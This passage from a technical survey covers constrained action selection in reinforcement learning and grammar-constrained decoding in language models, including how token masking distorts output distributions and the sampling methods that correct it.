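Newer methods have outperformed the benchmark's recommended baselines. In 2025, Hung and colleagues reported that ARAM, their resampling method, learned faster than Frank-Wolfe updates, FlowPG, and TD3-style and SAC agents trained on penalised proposals. On tasks with limits on the state, CV-Flows, the learned map of Brahmanage and colleagues, had higher returns than its baselines on all but the simplest task, where the results were comparable. It also had fewer violations on all but one of the harder tasks, where Frank-Wolfe updates had fewer violations but a much lower return.

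*Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) provides a more controlled test. It compares six methods under the same limits on how fast each joint's command can change, using four robots and both SAC and TD3. Two of the methods clip each joint to the same range, but only one of them, which follows Kasaura and colleagues, has a critic that takes the clipping into account. That method had the higher average return in all eight combinations of robot and algorithm. The difference was negligible with SAC on the Humanoid robot (5,204 versus 5,191), but with TD3 on Hopper, accounting for the clipping in the critic raised the return almost fourfold, from 849 to 3,256.

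The paper that introduces DD-SRad compares it with a map onto a fixed ball and attributes that map to Kasaura and colleagues. This baseline is weaker than their actual method, radial squashing, which stretches each direction to the edge of the feasible set and so can reach the whole interior of a box. The baseline's poor results are therefore not evidence against radial squashing.

Rankings also depend on the measure of success. In the simulation of a Unitree G1 humanoid on flat ground, the robot never fell when the critic ignored the clipping, and it fell in 5.7% of episodes when the critic took it into account. The version that fell still had the higher average return, 5,213 versus 4,954.

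Other recent studies hold the feasible set fixed but vary only one mechanism. Markgraf and colleagues compared two placements of projection, and Stolz and colleagues compared ways to compute the log-probability of a truncated policy. None of these studies compares replacement, projection, resampling and an exact mask on the same feasible set.

### Training steps and computing time

Krasowski and colleagues plotted reward against training steps, which favours methods that do a lot of computation per step. They discuss computation only in general terms. A discrete mask must check every action, while the computation a failsafe controller needs doesn't depend on the number of possible actions. If projection is a quadratic program, the computation it needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

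Kasaura and colleagues measured returns and computing time separately. When projection is a layer of the policy, each actor update requires a projection for every state in the training batch, so a batch of 100 states requires 100 projections. This differentiable layer was too slow to train on the larger robots with the intended batch sizes, so they had to repeat part of the comparison with a batch size of 16.

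With that batch size, the layer with a penalty had a return of 7,306 on HalfCheetah, compared with 6,787 for the TD3 agent trained on penalised proposals. The layer was competitive after the same number of steps but took far longer to train. The small batch also lowered the returns of faster methods. SAC with penalised proposals fell from 9,973 to 7,071. A comparison with identical settings can therefore understate how well a fast method would perform with settings suited to it.

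The two maps towards a centre did well with SAC at the small batch size but increased its running time by 140% to 150%. ARAM's lead over earlier methods was larger in wall-clock time than in training steps because it avoids solving most of the quadratic programs.

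## How does masking tokens change what a language model writes?

A language model writes one token at a time, so a constraint on the finished text has to be enforced as a limit on each next token. Locally constrained decoding masks every token that cannot continue a valid output. Developers use it when another program has to read the model's output, such as JSON (a text format made of named fields) or SQL (a language for database queries).

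### From a grammar to a mask

A grammar is a set of rules that generates all valid texts. For many formats, a program can turn the rules into a finite automaton, which is a set of states joined by transitions that are labelled with characters. Formats with unlimited nesting, such as brackets within brackets, also need a stack to remember what is still open. At each step, the program does the following:

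1. Find the states that the automaton can be in after the text so far.
2. Check for every token whether its characters lead to a state from which a valid ending is still reachable.
3. Set the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity and apply the softmax.
4. Permit the end-of-sequence token only if the text is already complete.

Suppose the output must be a JSON object with one integer field, such as `{"x":12}`. After `{"x":1`, the mask permits another digit or the closing brace, but no letter. The model can end the text only after the brace.

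Token boundaries often don't match the boundaries of grammar symbols. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of the token `({`, whose first character ends one unit of the grammar and whose second begins the next. A check that handles one unit at a time would forbid this token, although the two characters are valid in sequence. The paper's remedy, token healing, removes the token but keeps a record of the part that matched, here the parenthesis. The next token must then start with a parenthesis and continue according to the rule for the next unit, so `({` is allowed again.

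Computing the mask usually adds little time. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.83 milliseconds per token with a mask and 1.69 without one for an 8-billion-parameter model. Masking can take much longer if the rules change while the model writes, because the program has to rebuild the mask each time. To avoid this, the code generator of Li, Rahili and Zhao samples tokens from the model's probabilities, without repeats, until one is valid. This gives the same distribution as the mask, and in their tests it was more than three times as fast as compiling each new rule.

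How a grammar is written also affects speed, though not the output. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that two grammars for the same set of texts always give the same masks. But if a parser tracks every possible parse of the text, its work per token can grow with the square of the text's length under one grammar and stay constant under the other.

### Valid, unfinished and wrong outputs

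Alpay and Senturk also prove that every finished output is valid, because the mask allows only tokens that keep a valid ending reachable and lets the text end only when it is complete. The mask does not ensure that the text finishes. A model can keep writing opening braces, each of which is permitted, until it reaches its token limit.

Dang and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure happens in function calling, where the model has to name a function and its arguments. Each output was limited to 128 tokens, and the sampler kept four drafts of each answer. With an ordinary mask, 95.3% of outputs were valid in JSON and 98.1% in a format similar to Python. Masked text can be invalid only if it is unfinished, so the other outputs must have hit the limit, either through repetition or through length. A stricter mask that also accounts for the number of tokens left raised both figures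 to 100%.

A valid output can also have the wrong content. A query can follow the rules of SQL and ask for the wrong column, and a program can be grammatical but use a variable that doesn't exist. Li and colleagues rule out the second kind of error by updating the grammar as the program grows, so that it permits only variables that exist and have the right type. For a restricted version of the programming language Lua, they can guarantee that the code runs without errors, though no grammar can guarantee that it does what the user asked for.

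### The distortion from masking step by step

Suppose a model writes three bits and gives each of the eight strings a probability of 1/8. The output must contain exactly one 1, so the valid strings are 100, 010 and 001. Drawing whole strings until one is valid gives each valid string a probability of 1/3.

Stepwise masking instead makes 100 twice as likely as either 010 or 001. Both values of the first bit can lead to a valid string, so the mask removes nothing and the model writes a 1 with probability 1/2. The other two bits must then be 0, so 100 has probability 1/2. If the first bit is 0, the second can again be either value, so 010 and 001 have probability 1/4 each.

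| String | Unconstrained | Feasible mass at each step | Stepwise masking | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

To get the general formula, write $p$ for the model, $L$ for the set of valid texts and $Z_t$ for the feasible mass at step $t$. Masking divides each token's probability by $Z_t$, so a valid text $x$ has the probability

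$$q(x)=\prod_t\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{Z_t(x_{<t})}=\frac{p(x)}{\prod_t Z_t(x_{<t})}.$$

Conditioning divides $p(x)$ by the same number, $p(L)$, for every valid text. Masking divides by a product that depends on the text, and the ratio of the two results is

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x\mid L)}=\frac{p(L)}{\prod_t Z_t(x_{<t})}.$$

Masking therefore favours the texts where it removes the most probability. For the string 100, the product is 1/4 and $p(L)$ is 3/8, so masking makes it 1.5 times as likely as it should be.

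The missing factor is the probability that a prefix can still lead to a valid text when the model continues without a mask. Call it $h(y)$ for a prefix $y$. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of the next token $v$ is

$$p(v\mid y,L)=p(v\mid y)\,\frac{h(yv)}{h(y)}.$$

A mask replaces every positive $h(yv)$ by 1, however small. In the example, a string that starts with 1 is valid only if the next two bits are both 0, so $h(1)=1/4$, while $h(0)=1/2$. The correct odds that the first bit is 1 are therefore 1 to 2, but the mask leaves them at 1 to 1.

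Alpay and Senturk show that masking gives the correct distribution for the next token exactly when $h$ is the same for all permitted tokens. They also show that the KL divergence from the correct distribution is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest $h$ to the smallest. This bound can be loose. For the first bit, it is 0.69, but the actual divergence is only 0.06.

The distortion can be far larger in real code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete a call that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0, a machine learning library. The model's first choice was `matrix_rank`, the function's old name, which that version has replaced with `linalg.matrix_rank`.

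| Completion | Exists in PyTorch 2.0 | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | no | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The model starts with "matrix" 60% of the time, which the mask allows because `matrix_power` exists. After "matrix_", the model puts 99.59% of its probability on "rank". The mask removes "rank", and nearly all of its probability goes to "power", giving `matrix_power`, which computes something else. Conditioning would keep the correct function 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`, but masking makes it only about a third as likely as that function.

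AdapTrack corrects this distortion by going back to earlier tokens, and its gains over ordinary masking indicate how much harm the distortion does. The gains reached 361% on tasks that Li and colleagues built around renamed functions and 39% on similar cases from real code, but were at most 7.8% on HumanEval and 6.4% on MBPP, which are general programming benchmarks. The distortion thus does the most harm when the model's most probable answer becomes invalid only after several permitted tokens.

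Ordinary masking has a similar drawback when models write database queries. In tests by Dang and colleagues, 59.8% of queries written with it gave the right result. Adding a correction that reweighted eight parallel drafts raised this to 67.2%.

### Format constraints and reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether masks make models reason worse, in part because they disagree about what to compare masking with. Masking can make a valid text less likely than conditioning would, but never less likely than it is without a mask, because every $Z_t$ is at most 1 and so $q(x)\ge p(x)$. In the PyTorch example, masking raised the probability of the correct function from 19.21% to 20.12%.

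In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use this inequality to prove that a mask on the answer cannot lower accuracy if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the mask permits the correct answer. They tested the claim on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four words. The first two columns of results come from the same free reasoning, from which a second model call extracted the answer as plain text. In the last column, the model had to reason inside a JSON field.

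| Model | Free reasoning, answer without mask | Free reasoning, masked answer | Reasoning inside masked JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.7% | 66.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.5% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | 72.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9% | 68.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 84.1% | 86.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.8% | 89.9% | 77.0% |

Masking the answer raised every model's score by 3 to 6 points. The mask also required exactly four letters, which revealed the answer's length. Nguyen and colleagues found that this kind of information improved scores more consistently than constraining the format alone. Four of the six models scored 13 to 21 points lower when they reasoned in JSON than when they reasoned freely and only the answer was masked, although the JSON results varied widely between prompts.

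*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of the mask from the effect of asking for a format. The paper tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The models had no hidden reasoning phase in this comparison.

| Condition | Outputs in a valid format | Correct answers |
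|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Prompt asks for a format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Prompt asks for a format and a mask enforces it | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss came from the prompt. Asking for a format usually shortened the answer, by a median of 162 tokens, and correct answers most often became wrong when the length changed most. This happened about equally often with and without a mask.

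The mask had some large effects that don't show in the averages. For mathematics in JSON, turning it on increased the loss from 6.8 to 12.7 points in Qwen3-32B and from 11.9 to 22.8 in SmolLM3-3B. GPT-5.4 nano, a commercial model, lost 2.7 points on mathematics when prompted to use XML and 59.4 when a mask enforced it. With the mask on, it wrote placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem, instead of solving it. An older model from the same company got 87% on the same test, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training for structured output covered mainly JSON.

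The two studies score invalid outputs differently, which explains why these losses seem to contradict the inequality. If an output did not parse, Lee and colleagues still searched the text for an answer, so a correct answer in broken JSON counted as correct. Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong. A mask cannot make a correct and valid text less likely, so if no text is cut off before it ends, the losses must come from correct answers in invalid texts. When the mask forces such a text into the required format, the answer may change. Nguyen and colleagues already counted those answers as wrong, so the mask could not lower their scores.

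The appropriate scoring depends on how the output will be used. The mask helps a program that reads only valid JSON, because the program can't use a correct answer that it can't parse. For a person reading the output, the mask makes the answers slightly worse.

In both studies, the remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the answer. Compared with a single constrained call, having the open-weight models answer in free text and then reformat the answer in a second call gave significantly higher accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lower accuracy in 2. A hidden reasoning phase before the formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, but Nguyen and colleagues also tested switching the mask on when the model signals the end of its reasoning, which added fewer than 15.

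Model size also matters. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a schema takes up a larger share of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Such a model may have to write intermediate results to solve a problem, and a schema designed for software may leave no suitable place for them, so the model is likely to give a wrong answer in a valid format. Data from Lee and colleagues support a moderate effect of size. With a mask, OLMo lost 6.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.3 at 32 billion, but the two Qwen3 models lost 8.7 and 8.0.

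Factors other than size also matter. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format than when they answered in free text. Their developers do not publish enough about training to show why.

### Sampling under a mask during training

Many developers also mask tokens when they train a language model by reinforcement learning, often without a grammar. Top-k sampling masks all but the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling (also called nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and $p=0.95$, the sampler keeps the first three, whose feasible mass is 0.98, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Both methods avoid very improbable tokens, which can derail a long answer.

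If the update then uses the probabilities from before truncation, they don't match the ones used for sampling. As with naive masking in games, the gradient gains the extra term $\nabla\log Z$, which vanishes on average only if the advantage averages to zero in every state. This condition usually fails in language models. GRPO, a common algorithm, draws a group of answers to each question and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, the answer's reward minus the group's average. If most answers that share a beginning fail, the average advantage after that beginning is negative, and the extra term moves probability from the kept tokens to the excluded ones. The sampler never draws those tokens while they stay excluded, so no reward shows whether they are good.

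*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) reports how large the effect can be in 300-step runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The final entropy was 3.63 nats with truncated sampling and an uncorrected update, 0.69 without top-p truncation, and 0.54 with truncation and a matching update. An entropy of 3.63 nats is equivalent to a uniform choice among 38 tokens, and 0.69 to a uniform choice between two. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is very wide.

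The uncorrected run already used importance ratios like those in PPO, but they cannot repair the mismatch. As in off-policy masking, the ratio starts at $Z$ for every kept token, so it only shrinks the whole step slightly, and it gives no weight to tokens the sampler never draws. This fits the paper's finding that ratios and clipping left 98% of the drift after one update. Over four updates, they amplified the drift sevenfold.

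*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, describes a fix called Keep Sampling Mask. The program stores the set $S$ of tokens that the sampler kept at each position and applies the same mask in the update:

$$\pi_\theta^{S}(v\mid y)=\frac{\exp(l_v/T)}{\sum_{u\in S}\exp(l_u/T)}\quad\text{for } v\in S,$$

where $l_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $T$ is the sampling temperature, which makes the distribution flatter when it is high. Both policies then choose from the same tokens, as importance ratios require. DeepSeek's developers observed that top-p sampling with this mask kept the model's language consistent during training, but they gave no figures for a run without it.

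The program has to store the set because the nucleus depends on the policy. If the program recomputed it after an update, a token that the sampler drew might fall outside the new nucleus and have zero probability. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on a model that operates computers, therefore replays the recorded tokens at every position. The simplest alternative is to switch truncation off, as the experiments in *Stale but Stable* (2026) did, but the sampler then sometimes draws the improbable tokens that truncation is meant to avoid.

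Training with a mismatched sampler and no correction is now a minority practice. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift* surveyed training software, technical reports and published recipes, and found it in 7 of the 55 entries that disclosed how they sampled during training. Several software frameworks added corrections only in 2026.

Truncation can also be too strong. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) tests a method that adjusts the cut-off during training and often reached a given accuracy earlier than its baseline. But when some truncation applied to every sampled answer, training improved at first and then became unstable, with sharp rises in entropy and gradient size. A fallback that allowed sampling without truncation prevented the instability.

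In distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities, the mask should be applied only during sampling. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling the student's texts with $p=0.99$ but comparing the two models over the full vocabulary at each position. The loss is a sum over all tokens and doesn't depend on which one the sampler drew. Truncating the teacher would change the target, and the loss would become infinite wherever the student gave any probability to a token the teacher's mask had removed.

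Grammar masks can create a more extreme version of the same mismatch. A nucleus with $p=0.95$ always keeps a feasible mass of at least 0.95, but after "matrix_" in the PyTorch example the grammar leaves at most 0.0041. If the program divides the unmasked probability by the masked one, the ratio for "power" starts near 0.004, and that choice contributes almost nothing to the update. Applying the same mask to both probabilities is easier than with top-p, because a grammar mask depends only on the text and the program can recompute it.

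Training with a matching mask can also reduce the harm from the distortion. If `matrix_power` earns a low reward, the update lowers the probability of "matrix" at the earlier step, where the model can still choose `linalg.matrix_rank`. Masked tokens receive no direct gradient, so the model may still put most of its probability on "rank" after "matrix_" and write invalid code if a developer later removes the mask.

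## How can a language model be sampled from the true constrained distribution?

Training with a matching mask can offset the distortion that masking causes, but it changes the model. Other methods leave the model alone and correct the distortion while it writes. Their target is the model's own distribution conditioned on validity,

$$p(x\mid L)=\frac{p(x)}{p(L)}\quad\text{for } x\in L,$$

which keeps the relative probabilities of all valid texts. Redrawing whole texts until one is valid is exact but can take far too many drafts. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write test scripts for the database engine SQLite, and only 2 of 500 drafts satisfied their grammar. At that rate, 100 valid scripts would take about 25,000 drafts.

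Masking does not account for $h(y)$, the probability that the model would finish the prefix $y$ validly without a mask. A method that uses less compute has to correct for this. Some methods estimate $h$, and others sample with the mask and then correct the errors with weights or an acceptance test.

Papers on these methods use "resampling" for two operations. The first is drawing again after a rejection, which is what the word has meant so far. The second is duplicating promising partial texts and dropping poor ones, which we call "copying" here.

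### Learning from earlier texts

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, gave the problem its name and proposed an algorithm, ASAp, that estimates $h$ from the texts it has already generated:

1. Set the estimate $\hat h$ to 1 for every prefix that the mask permits and to 0 for all others.
2. Write a text, choosing each token $v$ with probability proportional to $p(v\mid y)\,\hat h(yv)$.
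3. Work backwards through the text and replace $\hat h(y)$ at each prefix by $\sum_v p(v\mid y)\,\hat h(yv)$.
4. Write the next text with the new estimates.

The first text therefore comes from the ordinary mask. The estimates never fall below the true values, and they converge to them as the number of texts grows. Take the earlier example of a model that writes three random bits, of which exactly one must be 1:

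| Texts written so far | Next text is 100 | Next text is 010 | Next text is 001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 100 and 010 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| All three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The distribution does not move steadily toward the target. After two texts it is as far away as it was at the start, because the program has recorded how much probability the constraint removes from two paths but still uses zero for the third.

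Park and colleagues generated 2,000 texts with Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems. On one problem, ASAp gave a correct program 1,588 times and the ordinary mask 12 times. On another, where convergence was slow, ASAp was correct 69 times and the mask 363 times. For some problems, the distance to the target had barely changed after 2,000 texts.

ASAp is slow because it learns only about prefixes it has visited. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) likens it to sampling without replacement and notes that ASAp performs much like plain rejection when the number of invalid texts grows exponentially with length. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) instead learns a correction that depends on the state of the grammar's parser, using 1,000 unconstrained texts per grammar. What is learned from one prefix then applies to others that leave the parser in similar states. The correction is approximate because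 the parser state omits wording that the grammar ignores but that may affect what the model writes next.

### Backtracking

ASAp uses what it learns from one text only when generating later texts. AdapTrack, by Li and colleagues, uses it immediately by backtracking. In their PyTorch example, once the program finds that "rank" is forbidden after "matrix_", the probability of starting with "matrix" should fall from 60.46% to 0.55%. The program therefore keeps "matrix" with probability 0.0055/0.6046 (0.91%), the new probability divided by the old, and otherwise draws a different first token. It applies the same test at every earlier position.

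Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack preserves the model's relative probabilities among the texts it has explored. The first text sampled still doesn't follow the target distribution exactly, because the method treats every unexplored prefix as certain to end validly. In the three-bit example, the first text is 100 with probability 5/18, or 28%. This is slightly below the target of 33%, but much closer to it than the 50% that masking gives.

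On a task with renamed TensorFlow functions, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B got 11.0% of the new names right with masking and 50.6% with AdapTrack's backtracking. AdapTrack called the language model about 60% more often than masking did in this test, and 20% more often with the old names. Capping backtracking at two to eight tokens kept most of the benefit. AdapTrack still has to check every possible next token at each new prefix, so it doesn't reduce the number of constraint checks.

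Li and colleagues repeated Park and colleagues' experiment to measure how close each method comes to the target distribution. The average divergence was 9.97 for AdapTrack, 11.46 for the mask and 11.90 for ASAp. These figures include an unknown constant, $-\log p(L)$, for each problem, so they can rank methods on the same problems but do not give the true distance.

### Revising a valid text

Markov chain Monte Carlo makes a series of random changes and accepts each one with a probability chosen so that the chain settles into the target distribution. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues apply it to whole texts:

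1. Write a text $x$ under the ordinary mask.
2. Pick a position in $x$, keep everything before it, and write the rest again under the mask to get $x'$.
3. Accept $x'$ with probability $\min\left(1,\frac{p(x')\,r(x\mid x')}{p(x)\,r(x'\mid x)}\right)$, where $r(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. Otherwise keep $x$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return the last text.

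The unknown $p(L)$ cancels in the ratio. In the simplest version, the program rewrites the whole text each time, and the ratio becomes $w(x')/w(x)$, where $w(x)=\prod_t Z_t$ is the product of the feasible masses along the text. In the three-bit example, $w$ is 1/4 for 100 and 1/2 for the other two strings, so the program always accepts a proposed move away from 100 but accepts a proposed move to it only half the time. The share of 100 falls from 50% to 37.5% after one step and 34.4% after two.

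With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ten steps, this restart version had a measured divergence five times lower than masking on the problems of Park and colleagues, and almost nine times lower than ASAp. Rewriting from a random position lowered the divergence by only a factor of 2 relative to masking, and favouring positions where the model was uncertain lowered it by a factor of 2.4. The measured divergences all include the same constant, so their ratios are not ratios of true distances.

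Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also used the texts as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by feeding software many varied inputs. An hour of fuzzing SQLite from 100 starting inputs covered 28.3% of the code's branches when the inputs came from masking, 29.9% with ASAp and 33.7% with the version that targets uncertain positions. A chain of two steps gave about the same coverage as masking, so the gain required a longer chain. With ten steps, the sampler generates up to eleven texts, some of them partial, for each one it returns.

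### Weighting and copying partial texts

Importance sampling can also use $w(x)$ directly as a weight. It draws several texts under the mask and picks one with probability proportional to $w(x)$. In the three-bit example, 100 comes up twice as often as each of the others but has half the weight, so the two effects cancel. The average weight under the mask is 3/8, which equals $p(L)$.

Each factor of the weight is available as soon as the model writes the token. Sequential Monte Carlo uses this information before the texts are finished. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for language models, at a cost similar to that of beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential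 Monte Carlo*, combined it with checks that are too slow to run on a whole vocabulary. Their program carries $N$ partial texts, known as particles:

1. Extend each unfinished text by one token under the mask.
2. Multiply its weight by the feasible mass $Z_t$ at that step, and by the change in its score on any slower check, such as running the code written so far.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, draw $N$ texts with replacement in proportion to their weights, and give every copy the average weight.

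The usual measure of how uneven the weights are is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. Ten equal weights give 10, while one weight of 1 and nine of 0.01 give 1.2. Loula and colleagues suggest copying when the effective sample size drops below a threshold such as $N/3$.

The experiments tested the method with ten particles on four tasks, using Llama 3 70B for data science and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models for the rest. The molecule column gives a drug-likeness score, and the other columns give accuracy. The data science task had no grammar.

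| Method | Formal planning goals | Molecules | Data science code | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Grammar mask and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, weights, slower checks and copying | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Correcting the mask's distortion helped with molecules and SQL but not with planning goals. Most of the improvement came from the slower checks, which change the target distribution as well as the sampling method and rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. In three of the four tasks, resampling matched or beat importance sampling while using a tenth as many particles.

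Loula and colleagues also estimated how close the output was to the target distribution, using one problem from each of four tasks. Weights brought the output closer in all four tasks, and copying brought it closer still in data science and planning goals. Copying also improved accuracy in those two tasks, which supports the view that a better approximation of the target produces better answers.

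### Checking only the tokens that come up

Masking requires checking every token in the vocabulary, and vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. Redrawing a single token until it passes requires far fewer checks, but it does not provide $Z_t$, which is needed to compute the weights. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) solves this problem with a method that returns both a token and an estimate of $Z_t$.

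Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens. The program knows their probabilities but not which ones are valid.

| Token | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Valid | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The true feasible mass is 0.30. One step might go as follows:

1. The program draws A, finds it invalid and removes it. The probabilities of B, C, D and E rescale to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.
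2. It draws B, which is valid, so B becomes the next token of the text. The rejected probability so far is $\psi=0.50$.
3. It keeps drawing from B, C, D and E until it finds a valid token again. It draws C, removes it, and then draws D. This second round serves only to estimate the weight, so D does not enter the text.
4. With $n=2$ rejections over both rounds, the estimate is $\frac{1-\psi}{n+1}=\frac{0.5}{3}=0.17$.

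The program never checked E. A single estimate can be far off. For example, it is 1 if both rounds succeed on their first draw. But the average estimate over all possible runs is exactly 0.30, and sequential Monte Carlo needs only independent estimates that are right on average.

Removing rejected tokens also reduces the number of draws. In the example, finding the next token takes 1.1 rejections on average, compared with 2.3 if rejected tokens can be drawn again. The reduction is much larger after "matrix_" in the PyTorch example, where redrawing without removing them would take more than 240 draws on average. Rejecting "rank" once removes 99.6% of the probability, and most of the rest is on "power", which is valid.

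Lipkin and colleagues tested the method with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Each table cell gives accuracy (or the molecule score) and the seconds per problem. The method in the second results column samples from the same distribution as a mask and does not use weights.

| Task | No constraint | Masked distribution, one text | Ten whole drafts, invalid ones discarded | Weighted rejection, five particles |
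|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 0.530 / 0.8 | 0.569 / 1.1 | 0.600 / 2.8 | 0.608 / 5.3 |
| JSON | 0.683 / 2.4 | 0.781 / 3.8 | 0.845 / 6.2 | 0.903 / 10.5 |
| Formal planning goals | 0.032 / 1.1 | 0.180 / 0.8 | 0.205 / 4.6 | 0.528 / 2.6 |
| Molecules | 0.150 / 0.5 | 0.568 / 0.6 | 0.539 / 2.0 | 0.568 / 1.5 |
| Text patterns | 0.570 / 0.1 | 0.993 / 0.1 | 0.781 / 0.3 | 0.990 / 0.4 |

On the text patterns, the program typically checked two or three tokens per step. Using a full mask gave the same accuracy but took 6.9 seconds per problem, about 50 times as long as checking only those tokens. The number of checks grows when the model puts more probability on tokens the constraint forbids, so the method runs faster with a better model.

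The weights and copies helped most with planning goals and JSON, where a prefix can pass the token check but have no valid ending. They added nothing for molecules and text patterns, where the check is exact. For SQL, discarding invalid drafts did almost as well in half the time. Lipkin and colleagues measured accuracy on these tasks, not distance to the target distribution, so the table is only indirect evidence of how closely the samples match it.

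### Estimating validity with a simpler model

All the particle methods so far start from a mask that ignores how likely a valid ending is. In 2026, Dang and colleagues replaced the mask with a proposal distribution that estimates this probability using a hidden Markov model. Such a model assumes that each token depends only on a hidden state, which depends only on the previous hidden state. The model is too simple to write good text, but its simplicity lets a program calculate exactly how likely it is to reach a valid ending within the remaining tokens, provided that a deterministic finite automaton describes the constraint.

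For function calls, Dang and colleagues trained the hidden Markov model on two million texts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which took two to five GPU hours in total. During generation, the program mixes the hidden Markov model's constrained prediction with the language model's own. The particle weights then correct the hidden Markov model's errors.

For function calls in JSON, this proposal had an accuracy of 70.5% with four particles, while the ordinary mask had 69.7% with sixteen. The results for SQL, on 500 questions, show which part of the method helped:

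| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Mask that counts remaining tokens | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Same, with hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With one particle, there are no alternatives to choose from, so the simple model's errors go uncorrected and accuracy falls. With eight particles, the simple model adds almost nothing to the stricter mask. In the function-calling tests, the simple model made generation 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained generation, whereas the stricter mask added only 10% to the time. For SQL at least, the stricter mask looks like the better proposal.

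### When valid texts are very rare

A low $p(L)$ is harmless if the mask removes about the same probability from every text, because the weights are then about equal. Problems arise when the most likely texts under the masked distribution are not the most likely under the target distribution. Loula and colleagues cite a result that the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the two distributions.

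Suppose 99% of masked texts have a weight of 0.0001 and the other 1% have a weight of 1. The target puts 99% of its probability on the second group, and the divergence is 4.5, which requires roughly $e^{4.5}$, or 90, particles. Ten particles miss the second group 90% of the time. All ten weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 10, its maximum, and the usual warning sign of a low value is absent. If one particle lands in the second group, it has nearly all the weight, and copying fills the set with texts that share its beginning.

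Copying also depends on an early signal. If the weights stay equal until the last few tokens, copying happens too late to favor the good beginnings, and the method does no better than importance sampling. Lipkin and colleagues describe a dead end under a rule that no word may exceed five letters. When a sentence about the cost of a fixed mortgage has reached "mortg", it has broken no rule yet, but the model has almost no sensible way to continue. Copying can rescue the run only if another particle avoided that word.

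A Markov chain has a similar difficulty. If it usually rewrites only the end of a text, it rarely changes the opening that caused the problem. Rewriting from the start avoids this, but the text improves only when masked sampling proposes something better. In the PyTorch example, a chain that starts at `matrix_power` accepts `linalg.matrix_rank` the first time it is proposed. That happens in a fifth of proposals, so ten steps are enough about nine times in ten. If masked sampling proposed the right function only once in a thousand attempts, ten steps would almost never be enough.

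### When conditioning is the wrong goal

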